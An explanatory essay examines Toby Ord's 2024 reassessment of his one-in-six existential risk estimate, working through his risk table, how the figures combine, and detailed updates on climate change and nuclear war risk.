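# Toby Ord's 2024 reassessment of his one-in-six estimate of existential risk

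## What did Ord estimate in 2020, and what does "one in six" mean?

In *The Precipice: Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity*, published in March 2020, Toby Ord put the chance of a catastrophe in which humanity loses its entire future at one in six within the next hundred years. Ord is a moral philosopher at Oxford University whose early work was on global health and poverty. He founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities, and helped start effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good.

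Almost four years later, Ord reassessed four of the biggest risks in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave on 4 February 2024 at the conference EA Global: Bay Area. He judged that the risk from climate change had fallen, that the risk from nuclear war had risen, and that for pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI) there had been a lot of change with no clear direction. He gave no new numbers. He said the old ones were round figures and "none of them have moved that far".

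The talk is sometimes dated July 2024 because Ord posted the transcript on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site, on 12 July, but it describes the world of early February. Ord says in it that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, would expire in exactly two years, which fits its expiry in early February 2026. He had to finish writing the book long before it went on sale, so by his own count the talk covers about five years of change, including all of COVID-19.

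### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Existential risk here means the probability of such a catastrophe. Human extinction is the clearest example. Ord also counts a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors could never recover, and a dystopia that nobody could escape. People might live for a very long time in either.

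A disaster could kill most of the people on Earth and still not count as an existential catastrophe, so long as the survivors eventually rebuilt. Ord used the Black Death as an example in *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview. It killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans and perhaps a tenth of the world's population, which would meet one common threshold for a "global catastrophe", the death of a tenth of humanity. But European civilisation did not collapse, and Ord does not think the plague posed an existential risk.

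Ord thinks survivors would probably rebuild after most disasters. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review The Precipice*, quotes his reasons: isolated peoples have founded civilisations independently at least seven times, and survivors would usually still have crops, livestock and plenty of already smelted iron in the ruins. So in Ord's view, an event could be the worst in human history and still have only a small chance of ending humanity's future.

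Ord told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, that he dates a catastrophe to the moment when humanity can no longer prevent it. For an asteroid, that would be the last day on which a deflection mission or a programme to stockpile food could have worked. With climate change, centuries could pass between that moment and the collapse of civilisation. Warming that passes the point of no return before 2120 therefore counts in full, even if civilisation fails long afterwards.

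### The 2020 table

Ord gathered his estimates into one table in chapter 6 of the book. Each estimate is the chance that a particular hazard causes an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. "Anthropogenic" means caused by humans.

| Hazard | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
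| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| **All natural risks** | **1 in 10,000** | **0.01%** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
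| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| **All anthropogenic risks** | **1 in 6** | **16.7%** |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** | **16.7%** |

The natural risks are tiny, which Ord infers from how long humanity has survived. *Homo sapiens* has lived through about 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction had been 1% in each, the chance of surviving this long would have been 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that one can infer from such a long track record that the natural risk is below about 1 in 2,000 per century. The argument doesn't cover dangers that humans have only recently created. It is also hard to apply to natural pandemics, because air travel and dense cities help diseases spread while modern medicine helps to stop them, so Ord lists those pandemics among the anthropogenic risks.

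Most rows combine the probability that an event happens with the probability that it would destroy humanity's potential if it did. The supervolcano row shows how much the second probability can matter. According to Alexander's review, large supervolcanic eruptions happen about once every 80,000 years, which is a chance of about 1 in 800 per century. Ord's figure is 1 in 10,000, so he must have put the chance that such an eruption destroys humanity's potential at something like 8%.

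For the same reason, Ord put nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. He thought a nuclear war could kill most people, but that enough would probably survive in places such as New Zealand and the tropical islands to repopulate the Earth. He had expected to show that warming could not pose much existential risk, but he told Wiblin and colleagues that this was harder than he had thought.

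Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, in which people deliberately made or modified the pathogen, is more than 300 times his estimate for natural ones. Natural pathogens evolve to spread, and killing the host is at most a side effect, whereas a weapons programme or an apocalyptic cult may be trying to kill as many people as possible. In 2020 Ord attributed most of the danger to such groups and rather little to gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new or stronger properties to study it. He doubted that an escaped strain would differ enough from its wild relatives to kill everyone.

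Unaligned AI means advanced AI whose goals conflict with human values and which humans cannot control. Ord explained the 1 in 10 to Wiblin and colleagues as the product of two guesses: a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity then fails to stay in charge of its future (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1). The 50% follows what he took to be the overall view of experts. The 20% has much less support. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Ord rejects the usual sceptical method for unprecedented events, which is to start with a minute probability and raise it only as hard evidence comes in. He prefers to start from an overall impression and adjust it in light of the evidence. The two methods give similar answers when evidence is plentiful. Evidence about AI was thin in 2020, so much of the 1 in 10 depends on Ord's choice of starting point.

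Ord wrote mainly about an AI system seizing control. He also mentioned a gradual shift of power to AI systems and deliberate misuse by people, but he didn't make clear whether the 1 in 10 estimate included them.

The last two rows deserve more attention than they get. "Other anthropogenic risks" includes inescapable dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes from other planets, hostile aliens and radical physics experiments. "Unforeseen" risks are those nobody has thought of yet. Together they come to about 5.3%, which is more than Ord gave to engineered pandemics and over fifty times what he gave to nuclear war. In 2024 he skipped both categories. He called climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI "four of the biggest risks", but only pandemics and AI are in the top four in his own table.

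### What kind of numbers these are

Ord's one in six is a personal degree of belief: how strongly he expected, after years of study, an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Nobody can check it by repeated trials, as they could check a fair die's one-in-six chance of landing on six. The next hundred years will happen only once, and humanity has never suffered an existential catastrophe from which to work out a rate.

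He tried to keep such beliefs apart from the numbers that scientists can defend. Astronomers, for instance, put the chance of an asteroid more than ten kilometres across hitting the Earth at about 1 in 1.5 million in an average century. They put it at least a hundred times lower for the coming century, because they have plotted the orbits of the asteroids they know. Comets are harder to spot. Ord had to use his own judgement about whether humanity would survive an impact, with or without stockpiled food, because that is harder still to estimate. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he did not expect readers of the book to feel compelled to accept his figures.

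Ord gave numerical estimates because he thought it would be almost irresponsible to write a whole book on these risks and describe them only in words. A "serious" risk could mean one in ten or one in a million, which is still enough to make people wear a seat belt. He wanted to convey the order of magnitude, and warned in the table's caption that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. That would put the AI risk anywhere from about 3% to 30%, and the climate risk anywhere from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 300. A risk can change a good deal within such a range without requiring a new rounded figure.

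### What Ord assumed about humanity's response

Ord compares humanity's position to Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-chambered gun. The University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* (2020) credits the cosmologist Martin Rees with drawing attention to those odds in a 2003 book. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that if the world carried on mostly ignoring these risks, his best guess for the total would be about one in three, or two bullets. He expected people to remove one of them, which brings the estimate down to one in six, and he thought a really determined effort could remove nearly all the risk.

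So the one-in-six estimate already reflects a fair amount of optimism. Ord's reasons for it concern the two largest named risks, engineered pandemics and AI. He thought both technologies would take time to mature, and he expected their power to become impossible to ignore as they did and near misses to frighten people. He also believed the arguments for caution were good enough to persuade a wide public if someone made them well.

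McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, describes Ord's 10% for AI as conditional on humanity making a significant effort to reduce the risk. Ord explained it slightly differently to Wiblin and colleagues. He gave a plain probability, his best guess of the chance that the catastrophe happens, with his uncertainty about humanity's response included. He chose this partly because "business as usual" is hard to define, since it could mean that present levels of effort stay fixed or that present trends continue.

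The difference affects how the estimate should change with news. Two people who start from one in three could both arrive at one in six. The first is certain that humanity will respond and that the response will halve the risk. The second gives even odds to a response that removes practically all the risk and to no response. When governments begin to act, only the second person has reason to cut the estimate sharply. Ord did not describe his expectations in enough detail to show exactly where he falls between these two. But his estimate should fall only when humanity does better than he expected, and it should rise when humanity does worse, even if there has been some visible progress.

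### How the rows combine into one in six

To combine the risks it is easiest to work with the chances of escaping them. If a hazard has probability p₁ of causing an existential catastrophe, humanity escapes it with probability 1 − p₁. Suppose that the hazards are independent, so that learning the outcome of one would tell us nothing about the rest. Then the chance of escaping all of them is the product of the separate chances, and the total risk is what remains:

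total = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Nine rows go into the sum. All natural risks together make one, to avoid counting volcanoes twice, and the other eight are the anthropogenic rows in the order of the table:

1 − (0.9999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.9999 × 0.9667 × 0.9 × 0.9667 × 0.98) ≈ 0.178

That is 17.8%, or 1 in 5.6, which rounds to one in six.

Adding the rows gives 19.0%, or about 1 in 5.3. The extra percentage point comes from double counting. For example, AI at 10% and engineered pandemics at 3.33% add up to 13.33%, but both would happen in 0.33% of cases, and addition counts those cases twice. The formula counts them once and gives 13.0%.

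The total of 17.8% assumes that the risks are independent, and the rows alone don't show whether they are. If no two of these catastrophes could occur in the same future, the total would be the sum of the rows, 19.0%. If the smaller risks occurred only in futures that also contained an AI catastrophe, the total would be just the 10% for AI. Some overlap beyond what independence implies seems likely, because hazards can share a cause. Ord's main example is war between great powers, which he thought effectively contributes more than a percentage point of existential risk over the century. It has no row in the table. Ord treats it as an existential risk factor, which *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), following him, defines as a situation or event that may not be an existential risk itself but can make an existential catastrophe more likely. A great-power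 war could raise the nuclear, pandemic and AI risks together. If the rows stay fixed, that kind of overlap makes the total somewhat lower than 17.8%.

Ord's printed total is 16.7%, and rounding alone would explain the gap between that and 17.8%. The 17.8% figure is the better baseline for measuring change since 2020, because a change in a single row can be visible in it but lost when the total is rounded to one in six.

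### Two ways for an estimate to change

Suppose a family estimates a one-in-fifty chance of a serious fire in their house over the next ten years. If they pay an electrician to replace the old wiring, a fire becomes less likely, which is a causal change. Now suppose the electrician opens the wall and finds that a previous owner had already replaced the wiring. The house is as safe as it was the day before, but the family should still lower their estimate, an evidential change, because they have learned that the danger was smaller all along.

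Ord drew the same distinction in 2024. He said that people have sometimes made risks lower or higher, and "sometimes we've discovered that they always were". Both kinds of change alter the estimate in the same way, but they can call for different conclusions. After a causal fall, people can take some credit for reducing the risk, but they could also raise it again. An evidential fall means that the 2020 estimate was already too high when Ord made it.

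The family might also have booked the rewiring before they made their estimate. The one in fifty would then already include it, so they would have no reason to revise it when the electrician turned up as agreed, but they would have to if she cancelled. Much of what governments and companies have done since 2020 raises the question of whether Ord's estimate already included it, since he had assumed a substantial response. He introduced the distinction itself while discussing climate change, where he saw one change of each kind.

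## Why did Ord say climate risk had fallen, and does the claim hold?

Ord splits the danger from climate change into three questions, which are how much carbon people will emit, how much warming that carbon will cause, and how much damage the warming will do. In 2024 he updated his answers to the first two, and had good reasons to think extreme warming was less likely on both counts. He said nothing new about damage. When a reader of the transcript pointed out that the evidence on damage had got worse, Ord replied that "'mixed' might be a better summary of Climate". The risk has probably still fallen since 2020, but by less than he suggested in the talk, and deliberate action explains less of the fall than he implied.

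### Why the extreme cases matter most

Much of the existential risk from climate change comes from the worst cases, in Ord's view. The risk is a sum over every amount of warming that might happen:

risk = sum of (chance of that much warming × chance that it causes an existential catastrophe)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that warming below 6°C poses no existential risk and that anything higher carries a 1% chance of existential catastrophe. A forecast centred on 3°C with a 10% chance of passing 6°C gives a risk of 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000, which is also Ord's 2020 figure for climate change. If better evidence cuts that 10% to 1%, the risk falls to 1 in 10,000, but the central forecast stays at 3°C and the likely harm to farming, coasts and health barely changes.

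Ord called the narrower forecast a mixed blessing because it also rules out some of the mildest outcomes. But those outcomes contributed almost nothing to existential risk, so losing them hardly raises it.

### How much carbon people will emit

Nobody can predict a century of energy policy, so climate modellers run their models on a handful of standard scenarios. Ord used the four Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) from the early 2010s, called RCP 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5. Each number is the extra heating in 2100 compared with pre-industrial times, in watts per square metre. According to RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists, the high-end scenarios go back to 2007, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, wanted a set wide enough to span the existing projections. RCP 8.5 was the top of that span, and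 many of the direst climate predictions assume it.

The world burns more and more coal in SSP5-8.5, the scenario that succeeded RCP 8.5. Its annual carbon dioxide emissions reach about 126 billion tonnes by 2100, according to Hausfather (2026) in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*. Actual emissions are now about 43 billion tonnes a year. But coal use has levelled off, solar and wind power and batteries have become cheap, and recent emissions have largely followed the middle of the old range of scenarios, as Utrecht University notes in *New global emission scenarios*.

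In April 2026 the scientists who design the climate scenarios dropped the highest emissions levels used in earlier ones. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* that such high emissions "have become implausible", citing the cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions. Their new highest scenario describes a world that rolls back its climate policies. Even in that scenario, emissions reach only 55 billion tonnes a year in 2100, and the total from 2024 to 2100 is half that of SSP5-8.5.

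*On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump took this as an admission that the UN's projections had been wrong. RealClimate responds that modellers introduce new scenarios for every round of climate models and had planned this change for years.

Hausfather ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model, so the results are comparable:

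| Scenario | Median warming in 2100 | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|
| RCP 8.5 | 4.9°C | 3.7–6.5°C |
| New "high": governments roll back policies | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.4°C |
| New "medium": policies stay as in 2025 | 2.9°C | 2.2–3.9°C |
| New "low": warming likely stays below 2°C | 1.8°C | 1.3–2.7°C |

The upper end of the range for the highest scenario has dropped by about 2°C. This supports Ord's main point about emissions.

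Ord's description of the present path was a little too hopeful, and fits a world in which governments keep most of their promises. He placed the path "somewhere between the lower two paths", meaning between RCP 2.6 and RCP 4.5. Hausfather compares the new medium scenario to the successor of RCP 4.5, so present policies lead to the upper edge of Ord's interval. The 2026 Emissions Gap Report from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Warming would be held to 2.6°C if countries carried out their pledges and then kept up a similar effort, and to about 2.1°C if they also met their net-zero targets.

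The outlook hasn't improved much since he spoke, either. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an independent assessment of government policy, projects 2.7°C of warming under current policies, slightly above the 2.6°C the tracker projected from 2021 to 2024. UNEP's figure fell from 3.1°C in 2024 to 2.8°C in 2025, then did not change in 2026. A change of method accounts for 0.1°C of the fall, according to *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), by the Dutch environmental agency PBL. UNEP's projection with pledges rose from 2.3–2.5°C in 2025 to 2.6°C in 2026. One of UNEP's co-authors blamed the American withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement and upward revisions of past emissions, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026).

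Carbon dioxide emissions are growing more slowly but have not started to fall. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a 0.4% drop in emissions from fossil fuels for the year, partly because the conflict in Iran disrupted oil supplies. Emissions from deforestation and other land use rose, so the total still went up, from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes. That total grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, down from 1.7% in the decade before. The slowdown is evidence that the world has left the RCP 8.5 path, but carbon is still building up in the atmosphere about as fast as ever.

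### How much of the improvement did people cause?

Ord presented the change in emissions as causal, meaning that people lowered the risk by responding to the threat. Hausfather's estimates support only part of this. Projected warming is about 1.7°C lower under today's policies than under SSP5-8.5, and he attributes roughly 0.7°C of that difference to progress. The remaining 1°C is there because SSP5-8.5 was never very likely, so most of the change is evidential in Ord's terms.

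Some of that evidence was also available before the book came out. Van Vuuren and colleagues cite critiques of the extreme scenarios going back to 2017. How far Ord's climate estimate should fall therefore depends on how likely he considered RCP 8.5 in 2020. If he gave it little weight, its retirement should hardly change his estimate. And since his figures already assumed that humanity would make some effort, the 0.7°C should have its full effect on the estimate only if he hadn't expected it.

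A further difficulty is turning "implausible" into a probability. Van Vuuren and colleagues call a scenario plausible if its likelihood is non-negligible, which they say is a subjective judgement. They decline to attach probabilities to their scenarios and accept that the real future could fall outside their range. They also assume that climate change does no damage to the societies in the scenarios, an assumption that matters most in the hottest ones.

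Judging a scenario implausible is good enough for planning sea walls, but it is less helpful for estimating a risk of 1 in 1,000. If emissions on the scale of RCP 8.5 had a 1% chance of happening, and would bring a 5% chance of existential catastrophe, they would contribute 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000. Most people would call that scenario implausible, yet it would account for half of Ord's estimate for climate change.

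### How strongly the climate responds

The standard measure of the climate's response is equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide over its pre-industrial level. If nothing else changed, a doubling would cause about 1.2°C of warming. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and warming alters the clouds that reflect sunlight. These feedbacks make the warming larger and much harder to calculate.

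In the simplest model, feedbacks return a fraction f of any warming as further warming, which is amplified in turn. The series adds up to:

sensitivity = 1.2 / (1 − f)

When f is 0.6, the sensitivity is 3°C. Raising f from 0.5 to 0.56 adds only about 0.3°C, but raising it from 0.7 to 0.76 adds a full degree, from 4 to 5°C. Modest uncertainty about feedbacks therefore leaves a long tail of high sensitivities, which is what matters for existential risk.

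When Ord wrote the book, the IPCC's likely range was 1.5 to 4.5°C, which had hardly changed in forty years of research since scientists first proposed it in 1979. In 2021 the IPCC narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C and gave a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. Its best estimate was 3°C, the midpoint of the old likely range.

The IPCC reached the new range by combining several kinds of evidence, each inconclusive alone. Satellite observations and detailed simulations showed more clearly how clouds respond to warming, and made very low sensitivities hard to defend. Warming since the nineteenth century and the heat absorbed by the oceans gave another check. Evidence from past climates did most to limit the upper end of the range, because if the sensitivity were very high, the last ice age should have been colder than the geological evidence indicates. A sensitivity above 5°C fits poorly with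 more than one of these kinds of evidence. Some of the newest climate models had sensitivities that high, but the IPCC did not count the models' values as a separate line of evidence.

Ord inferred from the old range that there had been about a one-in-six chance of a sensitivity above 4.5°C. In IPCC usage, "likely" means a probability of at least two-thirds, which leaves up to a third outside the range, and half of that is a sixth. This is a reasonable reading, but the IPCC did not state the one-in-six figure or say that the remaining probability splits evenly. The feedback formula suggests that more than half of it lies on the hot side, which would make the chance higher than one in six. But two-thirds is a minimum, and a higher probability for the range would leave less on either side.

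The same caution applies to his statement that the sensitivity is now 95% likely to be below 5°C. "Very likely" means at least 90%, and Ord again split the remaining probability evenly between values above and below the range. The IPCC expressed high confidence in the lower limit of 2°C but only medium confidence in the upper limit of 5°C, and his argument depends on the upper limit.

If both readings are correct, the new ranges imply about a one-in-six chance that climate sensitivity is above 4°C and a one-in-twenty chance that it is above 5°C. A smooth curve between those points gives roughly a 9% chance that it is above 4.5°C. That chance has fallen by nearly half since 2020, entirely because the evidence changed.

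### What the two changes do to the warming

Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds the same amount of warming, so a single formula can combine concentration and sensitivity:

equilibrium warming = sensitivity × log₂(concentration / 280 ppm)

Here 280 parts per million (ppm) is the pre-industrial concentration, and log₂ gives the number of doublings. RCP 8.5 reaches about 936 ppm in 2100, which is 1.74 doublings. RCP 4.5 reaches about 538 ppm, or 0.94 doublings.

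| Sensitivity | At 936 ppm (RCP 8.5) | At 538 ppm (RCP 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 5.2°C | 2.8°C |
| 4.5°C | 7.8°C | 4.2°C |
| 5°C | 8.7°C | 4.7°C |

Moving from RCP 8.5 to RCP 4.5 cuts warming by 46% at any given sensitivity. Lowering the top of the likely sensitivity range from 4.5 to 4°C cuts it by 11%, for example from 4.2 to 3.8°C at 538 ppm. The emissions news therefore matters far more than the new sensitivity range for anyone who had taken RCP 8.5 seriously, though the sensitivity news may be the larger part of the update for others. The table also shows that high sensitivity could offset most of the benefit of lower emissions, since a sensitivity of 5°C at the lower concentration produces almost as much warming as 3°C at the higher one.

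The formula gives the warming after the climate has fully adjusted, which takes centuries because the oceans are slow to heat up. For the concentration of 427.7 ppm that the Global Carbon Project expects in 2026, and a sensitivity of 3°C, it gives 1.8°C of eventual warming, compared with about 1.4°C so far. The formula also leaves out methane and other greenhouse gases, which add warming, and the fine particles in air pollution, which reflect sunlight and offset some of the warming. These errors partly cancel. For RCP 8.5, the formula gives 5.2°C at a sensitivity of 3°C, not far from Hausfather's median of 4.9°C for 2100.

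It also takes the concentration as given, although warming can itself release carbon from thawing permafrost, wetlands and wildfires. Ben Poulter, who co-wrote a September 2026 study of these releases, warned that they threaten to cause further warming, according to Common Dreams in *World Barreling Toward 'Irrecoverable Overshoot of 1.5°C,' Report Warns During COP31* (2026). Earlier generations of climate models mostly used preset concentrations and so missed much of this uncertainty. Many of the new runs will instead calculate the concentration from emissions, which may widen the range of projected warming again.

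Finally, the table and most public discussion stop at 2100. Hausfather gives the new medium scenario about a 3% chance of reaching 4°C by then, rising to about 25% by 2150 and eventually to about half if emissions continue. In the high scenario, the chance of passing 4°C by 2150 is around 60%, and about a fifth of the model runs pass 5°C. Some of the risk of extreme warming that seems to have disappeared therefore comes after 2100 instead. Given how Ord dates catastrophes, extreme warming in the 2150s belongs in his estimate if people have made it unavoidable by 2120.

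### How much damage the warming does

Soon after Ord posted his transcript, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who goes by jackva raised the missing question of how much harm a given amount of warming does. Jackva wrote that the evidence pointed to less warming, but that the IPCC had also concluded that the same amount of warming does more harm than previously thought. The comment included a "burning embers" chart from the IPCC's latest synthesis report.

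The chart has a vertical bar for each of five broad "reasons for concern", such as extreme weather and large, abrupt changes to the climate system. Each bar darkens with rising temperature as the IPCC's judgement of the risk goes from undetectable to very high. The newer bars, shown beside those from the 2014 assessment, turn dark at lower temperatures. Judging by eye, jackva estimated that some of the global bars had shifted by about a degree.

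Ord had not seen the chart before. He agreed that it "looks like a serious negative update", but said he didn't know exactly what it measured. In the same reply, he suggested "mixed". Jackva, whose own view was milder, thought the fall in expected warming would probably still outweigh the increase in expected damage, but that a complete account should include both.

The commenters then argued about how much to trust the chart. Jackva found it suspicious that every estimate of harm had moved to lower temperatures just as high temperatures were becoming less likely. The chart comes from a summary that governments approve line by line, and jackva thought the choice of what to show served to encourage action. The chart shows only discreetly that it assumes no adaptation (people do nothing to protect themselves), and it leaves out the fall in expected warming.

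Another commenter disagreed, arguing that studies of climate impacts very often assume no adaptation, so the chart may reflect the research behind it. The IPCC does not assign probabilities to emissions scenarios, so it had no agreed fall in expected warming to report. The commenter added that if the IPCC wanted to frighten people, it would do better to publicise the full range of risks instead of concentrating on "likely" outcomes. But the same commenter found the chart hard to interpret, because it isn't clear what "high" risk means or whether it has meant the same thing in successive reports. Jackva later clarified that the complaint was about selection and framing, and that the underlying science was sound.

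The doubt about definitions matters more here than the one about politics. If the meaning of "high" has changed between reports, the bars could change even though expected harm has not. Even if the meaning is the same, "very high" risk on this scale can mean widespread and irreversible damage that falls far short of ending humanity's future. A bar that darkens at 2°C instead of 3°C is therefore only weak evidence about whether civilisation could survive 6°C, though it is strong evidence of more suffering this century.

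Suppose we take the shift at face value anyway, and assume that a given level of warming now does the harm people once expected from one degree more. In Hausfather's runs, median warming in the highest scenario fell by 1.6°C between RCP 8.5 and its 2026 replacement, so a one-degree shift would cancel over half of that gain. It would cancel all of the 0.7°C that he credits to genuine progress. Jackva's expectation that the good news outweighs the bad therefore depends on having taken RCP 8.5 seriously in 2020, on the narrower range for climate sensitivity, or on the view that the chart has little to do with the extreme cases. The last is the strongest reason to think that Ord's original verdict was right.

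### Recent heat and tipping points

Ord's other reason for saying "mixed" was the unprecedented heat of 2023 and 2024. He had assumed it was a random fluctuation, but as it continued he found it more plausible that something new was happening.

A later reply in the thread pointed him to an analysis by the climate news site Carbon Brief. It found that the trend since 2009 was within the range of climate model projections, though both the observations and the models are uncertain. Faster warming is unsurprising because greenhouse gases are still accumulating and countries have been cleaning up air pollution that used to mask some of the warming. By late 2025, several annual reviews of the climate had found signs of acceleration, as the science magazine Eos noted in *UN Emissions Gap Report*.

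The heat would be worse news for existential risk if it meant that the climate was more sensitive than the IPCC thinks. The climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues argued in 2025 that it does. They think air pollution had been hiding more warming than most scientists assumed, so the planet must respond more strongly to greenhouse gases to have warmed as much as it did. They put the sensitivity at about 4.5°C, which is above the IPCC's likely range but inside its very likely one. If they are right, eventual warming at 538 ppm would be 4.2°C rather than 2.8°C, and the half of Ord's good news that rests on evidence about sensitivity would no longer hold.

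A few hot years can't settle the question. El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, raises global temperatures for about a year at a time, and one contributed to the heat of 2023 and 2024. The Global Carbon Project describes another powerful one in 2026. New temperature records after it would be weak evidence about sensitivity, and a subsequent cool year would be weak evidence against Hansen.

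UNEP's 2026 report warns of a different danger, irreversible damage to ice sheets, frozen ground, ocean circulation and coral reefs. The Mail & Guardian quotes the report's conclusion that warming above 1.5°C is now "imminent and unavoidable". Each further fraction of a degree, and each year above 1.5°C, makes this damage more likely. Some of these systems may have tipping points, thresholds beyond which they keep changing even if the warming stops.

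The tipping points that matter most to Ord's estimate are those that could turn moderate warming into extreme warming, such as a large release of carbon from frozen ground. They are also among the hardest to rule out by choosing a lower emissions scenario, because the extra carbon would not come from anything people chose to burn. Losing coral reefs or a large ice sheet matters less to the estimate, because humanity could have a long future without reefs, and the ice would take centuries or more to melt, which gives people time to move.

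## Why did Ord say nuclear risk had risen, and what has happened since?

Ord gave three reasons to think that nuclear risk had risen since 2020. Russia had invaded Ukraine, New START was about to expire with no replacement in sight, and a major private funder of arms control work had pulled out. The treaty lapsed in February 2026, as he expected, and there is good reason to think nuclear war is more likely than he thought when he wrote the book. There is much less reason to think that such a war would now be more dangerous to humanity's long-term future. Arsenals have hardly grown so far, and even doubling them might not double that danger.

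### The two parts of the risk

The existential risk from nuclear war is the product of two probabilities:

risk = chance of a large nuclear war × chance that the war causes an existential catastrophe

The first factor is the chance of onset and the second is severity. A large nuclear war here means one in which the United States and Russia, or countries with arsenals of that size, fire much of what they have. An onset probability of 10% over the century and a severity of 1% would give Ord's figure of 1 in 1,000, as would 2% and 5%. Both pairs of numbers are invented for illustration.

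The invasion of Ukraine affects only the chance that a nuclear war starts. The end of New START could affect both that chance and the harm a war would do. Rivals who know less about each other's forces may misjudge a crisis, and they may build up forces that would do more harm in a war. Private funding affects the risk less directly, through whatever influence experts outside government have on treaties and policy.

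### How close did the war in Ukraine come to a nuclear war?

In *The Precipice* Ord called it "almost unthinkable" that the great powers would go to war with each other this decade, though he added that a century is a long time. In 2024 he said that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers substantially closer to the brink. His 2020 judgement has literally held so far, since NATO countries have armed Ukraine without sending their own forces to fight Russia, but a direct war had become easy to imagine.

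His first example was the demand for a no-fly zone over Ukraine. President Volodymyr Zelensky asked NATO for one in March 2022. To enforce it, NATO pilots would have had to shoot down Russian aircraft and probably attack air defences on Russian soil. NATO refused because it did not want a war with Russia.

Ord also said that both the United States and Russia had made nuclear threats and taken steps to raise their readiness. This describes Russia better than the United States. Three days after the invasion of Ukraine began, President Vladimir Putin ordered his nuclear forces onto what he called a special regime of combat duty. American officials said they saw little sign of weapons moving, and did not change their own alert level. The United States postponed and later cancelled a routine missile test to avoid misunderstanding.

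The worst period seems to have been the autumn of 2022, when Russian troops were retreating. That October, President Joe Biden said that the risk of nuclear "Armageddon" was the highest since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The month after Ord's talk, David Sanger reported in the *New York Times* that the CIA had told Biden the chance of Russia using a nuclear weapon might rise to 50% or more if Russian lines collapsed and Ukrainian forces looked ready to retake Crimea.

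The 50% figure depended on a collapse that did not happen, and it covered any use of a nuclear weapon, most likely a small one on or near the battlefield. Suppose there was a 20% chance of the collapse, a 50% chance that Russia would respond with a nuclear weapon, and a 10% chance that the exchange would then grow into an all-out war. The chance of all-out war would be 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 1%, which would still be a lot of risk for a single season. The 20% and 10% are guesses, but the example shows how an alarming intelligence assessment can fit with a fairly small chance of all-out war, the kind of war that matters most to Ord's estimate.

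Ord said that the situation was not at "a Cuban missile crisis level" and that the tension had eased from its peak. The comparison seems fair, since American and Russian forces stayed apart in 2022. In 1962 American and Soviet forces confronted each other directly at sea, and the United States put its bombers on their highest alert ever.

### Why a frightening year may change the estimate only a little

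The danger of 2022 passed without anyone using a nuclear weapon, so an estimate of future risk should leave that danger out. The crisis still matters because it is evidence of how readily such crises arise, and because it did lasting harm to relations between Russia and the West, which changed the risk itself.

How long that harm lasts makes a large difference. Suppose that the chance of a large nuclear war is normally 0.1% a year:

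| Annual chance of a large nuclear war | Chance over 100 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% throughout | 9.5% |
| 0.3% for ten years, then 0.1% | 11.3% |
| 0.3% throughout | 26% |

With severity fixed at 1%, the overall risk rises from about 1 in 1,050 to 1 in 880 if the bad period lasts ten years, and both round to Ord's 1 in 1,000. If the bad period lasts all century, the risk rises to about 1 in 385. So Ord could consistently say the risk had risen and keep his figure, provided he expected relations to recover eventually.

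Nuclear-armed states have continued to take risks since the talk. India and Pakistan fought briefly in May 2025. India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) from SIPRI, the Stockholm research institute that publishes the standard yearly count of nuclear weapons. Both sides then took steps to avoid escalation. The episode counts against the idea that nuclear weapons prevent war between countries that have them, but it is also some evidence of restraint. It is weaker evidence about the risk of a large nuclear war, because the two countries have fewer than 400 warheads between them.

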